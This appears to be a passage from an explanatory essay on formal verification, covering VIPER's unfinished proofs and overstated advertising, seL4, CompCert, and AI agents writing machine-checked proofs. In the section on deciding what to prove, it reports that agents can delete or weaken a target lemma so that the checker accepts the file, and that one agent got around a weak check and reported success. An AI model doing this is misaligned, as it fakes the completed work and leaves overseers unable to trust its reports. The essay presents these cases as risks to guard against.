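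The block model did describe the arithmetic, so a proof at that level would have been much more valuable. Cohn divided the work into three tasks. She had to combine the formulas and the drawing into a single formal description, derive from it what the processor would do for every type of instruction, and show that the results matched the top level. She completed the first two. By May 1988 the partial proof ran to more than seven million inferences, according to MacKenzie, and she stopped there.

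Addition shows what was missing. At the top level, the specification adds one extra bit to the left of each 32-bit number by copying its leading bit, adds the two numbers, and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum. The block model adds the numbers without the extra bits and also keeps the last 32 bits. With four-bit numbers the two methods look like this:

- Block model: 1011 + 0110 = 10001, and the last four bits are 0001.
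- Top level: 11011 + 00110 = 100001, and the last four bits are again 0001.

They always agree, because carries move only to the left, so extra bits on the left can't affect the bits that remain. A person can see this in a minute, but proving it in HOL required a library of basic facts about bit strings, which nobody had yet built. Other cases were much less obvious. Cohn also lacked the designers' detailed knowledge of the circuit, and she thought the work was of too little research interest to justify the effort. She gave her results to the VIPER team, who looked them over and found no obvious errors.

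Even a finished proof would not have given a programmer what Hoare wanted. VIPER was supposed to stop if a sum overflowed, so running y := x + 1 with the largest possible x should have halted the chip instead of storing a negative number. But Brock and Hunt found no mention of signed numbers in the formal specification and no definition of what the overflow signal meant, so nobody could use the specification to prove that VIPER halted exactly when the true sum didn't fit.

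### Resets, time-outs and other exclusions

VIPER's top-level function described only how the chip normally fetched and carried out instructions. It omitted two safety features. An operator could reset the chip from outside, which cleared its registers, and the chip could time out if the memory failed to respond within a fixed number of clock cycles.

The block model did include resets and time-outs, so before Cohn could compare it with the top level, she had to assume that nobody reset the machine during an instruction, that the time-out never came into play, and that no error signal was present when an instruction began. Her results therefore held only under these conditions and did not cover what happens when the memory fails, which is when a time-out matters.

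These were reasonable assumptions, and Cohn thought them natural. RSRE also knew about the omissions. To describe a time-out at the top level, its scientists would have needed a notion of time and a way to represent a memory that might not respond, and they weren't confident they could extend their method that far. Brock and Hunt noted that their own firm, Computational Logic in Texas, had done so for an experimental processor, the FM8502. Hunt had designed that processor's predecessor, so the reviewers were also, in a sense, rivals. Cohn was troubled that the conditions, though explicit in the theorem, could easily be left out of a brochure.

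### Mistakes in the models that weren't in the chips

Cohn's work found mistakes in both the major-state model and the top-level specification. In the major-state model, the check for illegal instructions tested the previous instruction instead of the one VIPER had just fetched. Brock and Hunt called some of the major-state errors "blatant". These errors invalidated Cullyer's hand proof, which is a good argument for having a computer check proofs. Yet the manufactured chips appeared to have none of these faults.

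That was more lucky than reassuring, because the manufacturers were already building chips when Cohn began work on the major-state model, and they seem to have used different design documents. So an error in her models didn't imply an error in the hardware, and a correct model was only limited evidence that the hardware was correct. Cohn asked how much extra security verification provided when the links between designer, verifier and manufacturer were so weak.

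Her own translation of the block diagram contained a more worrying error. RSRE's drawing showed how the components were connected, and she had to combine it with the formulas, partly by guessing from matching names and notes in the text. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines, then derived plausible-looking results from the faulty description. She found the mistake only later, by an unsystematic inspection. HOL couldn't have caught it, because every step from the faulty description was valid and there was no formal original to compare the description with. Interpretability researchers who study a replacement network run the same risk.

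Below the block model, the designers relied on a method they called intelligent exhaustion, which used the fact that some inputs often don't matter. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the others are, so a simulator can mark the others "unknown" and check many cases at once. For an AND gate with 32 inputs, 33 patterns cover all 4,294,967,296 cases. RSRE used this method to find errors in the early circuit designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

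Adders don't have such shortcuts, because every bit can affect the final carry. Brock and Hunt estimated that checking the carry from n-bit addition takes around 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for four bits and about 17 billion for 32. So the team checked the ALU in eight four-bit slices and used ordinary engineering arguments for the circuitry joining them. Nobody proved that the 6,000 or so patterns for the whole chip covered every case. RSRE also ran the simulations in a different language from the higher-level proofs and translated between the two only by hand. A later retrospective on the VIPER project concluded that most of its problems had arisen at such joins between formalisms.

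In a foreword to the NASA review, Kershaw reported that in August 1989 RSRE had checked a newer version, VIPER 1A, with a better tool and had confirmed everything except some comparators with too many inputs. He also conceded Fetzer's point that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim to have proved a physical device correct. His team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right.

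### The sales claims and the lawsuit

At the end of 1986, VIPER's designers described using mathematics "to prove that gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". They made clear that part of the proof was unfinished, but press coverage and advertisements soon left this out. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and *Electronics Weekly* called it failsafe. Promotional material described a proof "that the chip conforms" to its specification, and another advertisement claimed the same for the gate-level logic.

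Cohn was willing to treat the claim about the chip as loose wording, but she wrote that the claim about the gates could be called false, since as far as she knew nobody had carried out a formal proof at or near that level. She warned that buyers who took such statements to mean that the design couldn't fail might cause a catastrophe. Brock and Hunt also concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", though it had been tested and checked thoroughly by normal engineering standards. Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of their draft.

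By then others had money at stake. Charter Technologies, a small firm in Worcester, had taken a licence in 1988 to sell VIPER's software tools. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* article in which Charter claimed that it hadn't seen Cohn's May 1988 report until mid-1989, although RSRE had received it. The same article reported that Teknis, an Australian firm using VIPER in a A$12 million railway signalling and crossing project, was threatening legal action against Charter and the ministry. The ministry responded that it was all "a matter of interpretation of the words".

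In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry in the High Court. According to MacKenzie, Charter complained, among other things, that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by saying its design was proved. The ministry contested the case vigorously, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing. In June 1991 the MP Tam Dalyell asked about the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability, and the minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer (Hansard 1991).

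MacKenzie only partly blames the false claims for VIPER's limited adoption. The processor was also too simple and slow for many uses, and customers preferred processors whose bugs they already knew. By the time of the lawsuit, one defence project and the Australian railway system had adopted it, and nobody had found a bug in the chips.

He presents the case as one that would have forced a court to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. A looser standard of proof than Brock and Hunt's does little to defend the advertisements. Some people would call their standard too strict, because mathematicians rarely write fully formal proofs, but a reader who accepted informal proofs would still have found no argument that the simulation patterns covered every case, and no completed comparison of the block model's arithmetic with the top level.

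### Stating the level and the assumptions

Cohn wanted anyone who called a system "verified" to say which levels of description the proof connected, which features it left out, and what it assumed about normal operation. She praised VIPER's designers for attempting verification. But she guessed that the correctness of an abstract design still contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems, compared with staff training, mechanical parts and much else. For very hazardous uses, a chip verified only at an abstract level didn't yet seem to her significantly safer than any other.

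People who verified later systems kept testing for related reasons. Paulson reports that the developers of the seL4 kernel still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, and also test the proved code to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

Under Cohn's rules, an accurate advertisement for VIPER in 1989 would have said roughly that a computer had checked that two abstract models of the processor agree on the effect of every type of instruction, whatever its arithmetic unit computes. It would have added that neither model covers external resets or memory time-outs, and that no complete proof connects the models to the circuit. Few people would have bought a chip on those terms alone, but Teknis could have used them to work out what it still needed to test before using VIPER to control a railway crossing.

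## seL4, an operating-system kernel proved to match its specification

VIPER's suppliers advertised a chain of proofs that nobody had finished. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed such a chain for the operating-system kernel seL4. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows, even if the programs running on it are malicious.

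The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and researchers still cite that effort to explain why most software has no proof. AI systems have begun to write proofs far longer than seL4's, so the effort required may no longer be the main obstacle.

### What a microkernel leaves out

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing can protect the rest of the machine from its bugs. Conventional kernels include device drivers and file systems, so a bug in one driver can crash the computer or let an attacker take it over. A microkernel contains only what has to run in privileged mode, such as the code that controls access to memory and switches between programs. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs.

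seL4 is small, so there is much less to prove. It consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which spells out individual machine instructions. Klein and colleagues concluded that full verification was practical for programs of about 10,000 lines of C, a tiny fraction of the size of a conventional kernel.

A microkernel is hard to verify for its size, though, because its parts depend heavily on one another. Maurer's method of proving each subroutine separately works best when subroutines only exchange plain values, but in a kernel many functions change the same data in memory. Verifiers therefore rely on invariants, statements that every function has to keep true. One of seL4's invariants is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Even a function unrelated to memory allocation could break it with a stray write, so verifiers have to check every function. With f functions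 and i invariants there are f × i checks, so doubling both quadruples the work. Klein and colleagues proved about 80 such invariants.

### Designing the kernel and the proof together

The team wrote seL4 from scratch to design it for proof. The developers first built a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. The developers could run real programs on the prototype while the verifiers tried to prove properties of it, and the two groups revised the design until it settled. The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast. The final proof is about the C code, so nobody has to trust that they rewrote it correctly.

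Many design decisions made the proof easier:

- seL4 leaves decisions about how to share out memory to programs outside the kernel. The verifiers had to prove that the kernel's mechanism was safe, but not that anyone used it sensibly.
- The kernel switches interrupts off while it works, since code that can lose control at any moment is much harder to reason about. Long operations check at a few chosen points whether an interrupt is waiting.
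- The verified version ran on a single processor, so two copies of the kernel could never change the same data at once.
- The programmers gave up several features of C, including "goto" statements, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable.

Even so, seL4 ran about as fast as similar microkernels. The verifiers could also ask for changes, and their first proof led to about 300 in the abstract specification and 200 in the more detailed one. Roughly half fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues considered the freedom to request changes essential to finishing on time. Interpretability researchers rarely have it, because a trained network has no author who can rewrite the parts that are hard to analyze.

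### From specification to C code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does, the executable specification describes how the kernel does it, and the C code is the source that gets compiled. They differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which decides which thread (a strand of a running program) gets the processor next.

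- In the abstract specification, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or else the idle thread, which does nothing.
- In the executable specification, it searches queues of threads from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first one that is ready. It picks the idle thread only if it finds none.
- The C code does the same search using arrays, pointers and some optimised bookkeeping.

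If threads A and B are ready and A has the higher priority, the abstract specification allows the kernel to run A, B or the idle thread. The executable specification allows only A. Since A is one of the abstract specification's allowed choices, the executable specification refines it on this point. The C code must also pick A.

The team proved refinement for the whole kernel using a method called forward simulation. They defined when a detailed state of the kernel matches an abstract state, then showed that whenever two states match and the detailed kernel takes a step, the abstract kernel has a permitted step that leads to a matching state. So if the two match at the start, they still match after any number of steps. The theorem covers malicious programs because the model lets user programs make any change to memory they have access to.

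The team used this method to prove that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification.

The specifications treat integers as finite machine words, so the verifiers couldn't overlook the kind of overflow that breaks y := x + 1, and they proved that the C code contains no such errors. The specification problem remains, because the abstract description of the scheduler, on its own, would allow a kernel that always picked the idle thread and never ran any other thread. The executable specification rules this out, so anyone who relies on thread priorities has to read that more detailed specification.

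The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and early use and 144 while proving the code correct. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

### Later proofs about security and machine code

Klein and colleagues warned that their proof didn't make seL4 "secure for any purpose", since security needs its own definition. The seL4 project has since proved three security properties for some versions of the kernel. These are integrity (a program can't change data without authorisation), confidentiality (it can't learn information without authorisation) and availability (it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources). All three depend on the system's configuration. Integrity, for instance, fails if someone gives two programs that are meant to be isolated write access to each other's memory. A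 further proof shows that a particular program correctly configures the system from a written description.

The project also removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors. An automatic tool now checks that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code should, though it relies partly on automatic solvers that offer less assurance than Isabelle.

These proofs exist only for particular configurations. According to Proofcraft (2026), a company led by two of the original verifiers, the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was not finished until August 2026. Until June 2026, the confidentiality proof required developers to fix a timetable for all the separated parts of a system and compile it into the kernel, which made the proof hard to use in practice. Proofcraft has extended the proof to timetables that can change while the system runs.

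### What the project still assumes

In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were all correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list:

- **Start-up code.** The proofs begin once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state, so they leave out the same 1,200 lines.
- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines for Arm processors, and similar amounts for others, handle entering and leaving the kernel and direct access to hardware.
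- **Caches and address translation.** Processors keep fast copies of memory contents and of the tables that locate them. The proofs assume that the kernel manages both correctly.
- **Devices that write to memory directly.** Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs separate verification.
- **Timing.** A program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover this.

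The team also had to argue informally that the kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. They proved a list of conditions for this, but they couldn't use Isabelle to check whether the list was complete.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Although the project is reporting on its own work, this is good evidence for the proof, because the same careful programmers wrote both the verified and unverified parts. It also supports Cohn's demand that anyone selling a verified system list what the proof leaves out, since that is where seL4's defects were found.

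### Counting the cost

Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 25 person-years because they cover different work. Klein and colleagues put the proof work specific to seL4 at 11 person-years, 8 for the first refinement and 3 for the second. Research, tools and libraries took another 9, bringing the proof to 20. Specifying, designing, writing and testing the kernel took about 2.5 more, for a total of about 22.5. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the kernel, gives a total of about 25. Klein and colleagues thought they could repeat the whole job for a new kernel in 8 person-years.

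The two refinement proofs come to 165,000 lines, or 200,000 with frameworks, libraries and generated proofs. They cover 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, so each verified line needed on average 22 lines of refinement proof, or about 27 lines counting everything. The work took 20 person-years, so the team verified 375 lines of C per person per year, or fewer than two per working day.

That was expensive for ordinary software but not for software that needs high assurance. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a demanding security certification. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost about $8.7 million and provided less assurance than the proof.

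Larger systems looked much harder to verify. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large verification projects. The study suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. If so, a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long.

### What it costs to change a verified kernel

Once a kernel has a proof, any change to its code may also require changing the proof. Klein and colleagues recorded how much work several kinds of change took.

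| Change to the kernel | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | Small | Roughly in proportion to the change |
| New call combining existing calls | One day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, a faster way to answer messages | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

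The last two rows show that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. Adding interrupts and address spaces changed 12% of the Haskell code and added another 37%, and reproving the result took about 32% of the verification effort up to then. Reply capabilities affected less than a twentieth of the code but took 17% of the original proof effort, because they broke invariants that much of the kernel relied on. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had doubted that a proof would survive even a small edit. seL4's proof survived this one, but updating it took a person-year. In return, the developers no longer had to fix bugs in verified code.

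Maintenance on this scale delays new features. seL4's mixed-criticality version lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely, and carmakers are among its intended users. Proofcraft finished the first correctness proof for this version in June 2026, so far only for RISC-V processors. Until then, anyone who wanted this version had to do without the proof.

seL4's developers intended it for embedded systems, the computers inside other equipment, where a critical program may have to run beside others that nobody fully trusts. It has been in use for over a decade. Governments pay for much of the recent proof work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the Arm confidentiality proof, the US defence research agency DARPA is funding the transfer of the mixed-criticality proof to Arm, and Germany's Cyberagentur is funding work on running separate copies of seL4 on several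 processor cores.

### Language models on seL4's own theorems

The seL4 proofs are public, so researchers can delete the human-written proof of a theorem, ask a language model for a new one and let Isabelle check it. Early in 2026 several groups did this with small models that a company could run on its own computers.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with older kinds of automation. Given the current state of a proof, the model generates 128 possible next steps, and Isabelle tries each one. Other tools repair some of the failed steps and discard states that have a counterexample. The search then continues from the most promising remaining states. If it gets stuck, Isabelle's existing automatic prover, Sledgehammer, makes a final attempt.

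The system proved 77.6% of the test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It did best on theorems with short proofs, and its success rate fell to about 20% on the 393 theorems whose human proofs ran to more than ten lines. The human proofs of the theorems it proved made up only 36.2% of the proof lines in the test, so a project that delegated its proofs to this system would still have most of the work left to do.

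In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to write a whole proof at once and explain each step. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 attempts at each. With five attempts, it proved 37%. The proofs it found averaged about two steps. It did worse on theorems linking the executable specification to the C code, proving 13 of 46.

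Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used, which someone proving a new theorem would have to find. On a set of 105 theorems, the trained model succeeded 54% of the time with this help and 23% without it. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds useful material automatically by searching for fragments of earlier proofs that passed through similar states. It raised success rates on seL4 theorems by up to 26 percentage points over earlier systems, using models as old as GPT-3.5.

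All of these models were far weaker than the best available in 2026, so their success rates are a minimum for what those newer models could achieve. The experiments are more useful for showing that the difficult parts were writing long proofs and finding relevant lemmas.

### Coding agents on other verified systems

By the summer, general coding agents had overcome both difficulties on at least one large body of proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested one such agent, Claude Code, on Iris, a framework written in Rocq for proving things about programs whose parts run at the same time. Experts can spend hours or days on a single Iris lemma.

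The researchers removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and kept their statements. The agent could read the surrounding files but had no internet access. For each lemma, it wrote a proof and Rocq checked it. If the proof failed, the agent received the error message and tried again, up to 30 times. It proved every lemma, 79% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. The hardest took 4.7 hours. No human intervened after the run started.

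Iris's original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues found that, apart from trivial one-line cases, the new proofs differed from the old ones. The agent also proved 72 lemmas from an unfinished Lean version of Iris that had not yet been proved in Lean. Rocq proofs of those lemmas already existed, so the test doesn't completely rule out help from memory.

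A more serious limitation is that the experiment supplied every intermediate statement. Choosing the thousands of lemmas that divide a hard problem into manageable steps is a large part of an expert's job. On seL4, 80% of the effort in the first refinement went into establishing invariants, and only 20% into showing that the two descriptions corresponded. The experiment therefore left out some of the most laborious work.

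Other projects have asked agents to do that work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that receives only the top-level requirements and a fixed set of trusted definitions. Its agent writes the specifications of the internal functions as well as the proofs. It produced a new proof for the cryptographic library curve25519-dalek without changing the code that runs. Three people had earlier spent five months verifying the same library.

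*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the nearest counterpart to seL4, a project to verify a small teaching operating system called xv6. Many Claude Code agents work on it in parallel, and by September they had written 1.6 million lines of Rocq, eight times the length of the original seL4 proof. The agents write specifications for individual functions. The researchers don't fully trust these specifications and don't need to, because if a mistake in one conflicts with another part of the kernel, the proof of the top-level theorem fails.

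Mistakes in intermediate statements are mostly a nuisance, since the checker exposes the ones that matter. So AI can take over a large share of the labor that seL4 required, including much of the search for invariants. For the same reason, it should reduce the work of maintaining the proofs. When a change like reply capabilities breaks an invariant, agents can propose a new one and repair hundreds of proofs, although nobody has yet published measurements of this on seL4.

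### Proofs of code that nobody designed for proof

seL4's developers had to shape their code around the proof, and AI has begun to relax that condition as well. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, in its unmodified machine-code form. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. In the company's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, put the figure at over three million, so such counts are clearly rough. Nobody had proved these properties of the code before, so the agents can't have copied the result.

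Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries total 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, they would have taken 18,000 person-years to write. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the AI tends to write longer proofs than people do, but even a tenth of that work is more than any human team could have attempted.

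However, the properties are much weaker than seL4's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks, on any input under 64 megabytes. A library could meet this specification and still always give wrong answers. The proofs also assume a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

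The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test calls a library's functions in one order. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that a specification derived from such a test covers only that order, though real programs may call the functions in many others. Using existing tests is still a clever way to get thousands of pages' worth of proof without anyone writing a specification by hand, and it works because almost nobody wants a program to crash.

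Some code has to be changed before it can be verified. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 completed proofs about a widely used compression library, but the verification tool couldn't handle the unusual control flow of one central function. The verified version replaces that function with one whose control flow is more regular, much as seL4's programmers had to give up "goto".

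### Deciding what to prove

If the top-level statement is wrong, nothing exposes the error. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct but that still had defects. In one case, the agent derived cryptographic keys in the wrong arrangement, and the code still passed every check. In another, an encoder was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. Specifications for real software can therefore be as weak as the one that y := 7 satisfied.

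Agents can also make a theorem easier to prove without telling anyone. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent free to edit a file can get Rocq to accept it by deleting or weakening the lemma the agent was supposed to prove. Their software therefore checks separately that each original statement remains in the file unchanged. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Human verifiers could have done the same, but they had little reason to, and their colleagues would probably have noticed.

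The reliability of the proof checker is also in question. Klein and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that a bug in Isabelle would affect their result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make verification mainstream, partly because it doesn't matter if a model makes things up as long as the checker rejects every invalid proof. The Lean bugs of summer 2026 weakened that argument. In response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, as its creator, de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude, under close human supervision, wrote one of them and proved that its checking method is consistent. The official checker has to check that proof, so the arrangement is partly circular, but several programs with different code would now have to accept a false theorem for it to pass.

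Kleppmann's forecast about cost looks right so far. The bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec*. That work is harder to delegate, because only people can say what they want from a program. On liblzma, agents could propose changes to a specification, but a human had to approve each one. On libsignal, a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that readers have to trust, including a description of how the processor behaves. The trusted part is three times as long as seL4's C code.

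## CompCert and the bugs found in verified software

The seL4 proof was about C code, so the team at first had to assume that their compiler translated that code correctly. But *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of the compiler GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, that compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 as though 1 were larger. Because of an error like this, a compiled program can fail to do what was proved about its source code, without anyone noticing.

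Xavier Leroy's answer was to prove the compiler correct too. His compiler, CompCert, is practical to use, and other researchers have since tried hard to find bugs in it. Their results, along with those from a similar search for bugs in three verified distributed systems, are the best evidence on where bugs in verified software lie.

### What a compiler has to preserve

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), defined a compiler's correctness by what someone outside the compiled program could observe. A behaviour, B, records whether the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" (for example, by reading past the end of an array), along with its inputs and outputs on the way. For a source program S and its compiled version C, the theorem is:

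S never goes wrong ⇒ (for every B, if C can show B, then S can show B)

So the compiled code C refines the source program S. Leroy didn't require the two to behave identically, because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression. An optimiser may also delete a division by zero if nothing uses the result, and then the compiled code keeps running where the source program would have crashed.

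If someone has proved that S meets a specification, this theorem extends the result to C. It doesn't cover source programs that can go wrong. It also applies only when the compiler produces output, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, much as y := 7 satisfied y > 0. Leroy left it to testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

### Why compilers suit proof

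In *Verifying a compiler* (2011), Leroy called compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". The specification requires only that translation preserve a program's meaning, whatever the program is for, so the same statement covers a payroll system and a flight controller. A payroll system's requirements change with pay rates, but the compiler's requirement has stayed much the same since the first compiler proof, for arithmetic expressions, which CompCert's *Context and motivations* dates to 1967. It relies on definitions in the C standard and the processor manual, which programmers need whether or not anyone verifies a compiler.

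Turning those documents into mathematics was still hard. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that an early challenge was writing a realistic semantics for C, a formal account of what C programs do. According to Yang and colleagues, the 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, where anything may happen, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose.

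In C, y := x + 1 is undefined when x is a signed integer and the addition overflows. Yang and colleagues found that several compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true, yet also computed the largest integer plus one as the most negative integer. CompCert's semantics defines the result of overflow, so the compiled program produces that result whether or not the user wanted it.

### Fourteen passes and the proof of one

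CompCert's verified part compiles a program in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages that get progressively closer to PowerPC instructions. Early passes remove C's types and simplify its loops. Later ones select instructions, optimise the program and lay out its memory. Each pass has its own preservation proof. These proofs combine into one because refinement is transitive and each pass outputs a program in an exactly defined language. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had doubted that small proofs could add up in this way.

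The pass that Leroy explains in detail is register allocation. Before it, a program can use any number of temporary variables. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots inside it, so the compiler has to decide which variables can share one. For example:

1. a := x + 1
2. b := a + x
3. return b

After step 1 the program still needs both x and a, so they must have separate registers, R1 and R2. After step 2 it needs only b, so b can reuse x's register, R1. If x starts at 5, the two versions run as follows.

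| Moment | Variables in the original | Registers in the compiled version | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 5 | R1 = 5 | x |
| After step 1 | x = 5, a = 6 | R1 = 5, R2 = 6 | x, a |
| After step 2 | x = 5, a = 6, b = 11 | R1 = 11, R2 = 6 | b |

Leroy required a variable to equal its register only while the program still needs that variable. A proof that required this of every variable would fail after step 2, when x is 5 but R1 holds 11. If Leroy's condition holds before an instruction, both versions compute the same value, because the instruction reads only variables the program still needs. Storing the value can't overwrite anything the program needs later, because variables needed at the same time never share a register. The condition therefore still holds afterwards and, as in seL4's simulation proof, after any number of steps, so the two versions have the same inputs and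 outputs throughout.

The algorithm that chooses registers in CompCert is unverified, but a small verified checker inspects its answer each time and stops the compilation if it breaks the rules. A bad choice can make CompCert reject a program but can't make CompCert compile it incorrectly. Isabelle protects its users from a language model's bad proofs in the same way.

The whole development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. The proof was a little over five times as long as the compiler code, a much lower ratio than seL4's. On a small set of tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran on average 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at its second optimisation level. Leroy considered this good enough for critical embedded software.

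In 2009 nobody had verified CompCert's parser, which turns C text into the compiler's first internal language, or the assembler and linker, which produce the final binary. Users also had to trust Rocq, the tools that turned Rocq code into a running compiler, and the formal semantics of C and of PowerPC instructions. Leroy worried least about Rocq and most about the semantics.

seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, had the same worry. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, quote him explaining why CompCert wouldn't complete seL4's chain of proofs. The two projects use different logics, and he couldn't be certain that they made the same assumptions about C. Two valid proofs may fail to join if they disagree about the language between them.

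### Random programs against eleven compilers

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Utah, spent three years testing compilers with a program called Csmith. It works as follows:

1. Csmith writes a random C program, choosing each construct according to a table of probabilities.
2. The researchers compile the program with several compilers and run each version.
3. Each version prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of the program's global variables.
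4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually shows which.

Nobody has to know a test program's correct output in advance, but the program must have exactly one meaning. Much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code is there to avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour. For example, Csmith wraps arithmetic that might overflow in functions that check for overflow first.

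The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler, including some routinely used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert was one of the eleven compilers, and the team spent about six CPU-years testing it. It miscompiled the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The bracketed part is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled code returned false. The researchers found this bug and five similar ones in CompCert's unverified front end. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover C's trickier type conversions.

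Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC. One instruction stores an offset in 16 bits, so the offset can't go below −32,768, but CompCert generated one of −44,432. The description omitted the limit, so the proof still succeeded. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the bugs produced no wrong program. The team also found a handful of crashes.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* reports that Csmith, a random program generator, found no errors in CompCert's optimising passes, although it found such errors in all the other compilers tested. Csmith was designed to stress exactly those passes, so this is strong evidence for the proof. By early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith couldn't find wrong-code errors. The evidence doesn't extend to floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, which Csmith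 didn't generate.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Unlike a compiler, which does one job on one machine, a distributed system has several servers that must keep consistent copies of the same data while some of them crash and the network loses or repeats messages. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it and simulating faults in the network and file system.

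| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked a message that the prover had crashed, and then reported any program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to carry out each request only once |

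The interface code passes messages and files between the verified program and the operating system, and is usually only a few hundred lines long. Nine of its 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none of these bugs.

To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines so that servers no longer discarded duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property, and they added a comment to the code. This may be a fair reading of the definition, but a bank using a program with this flaw could process the same transfer twice.

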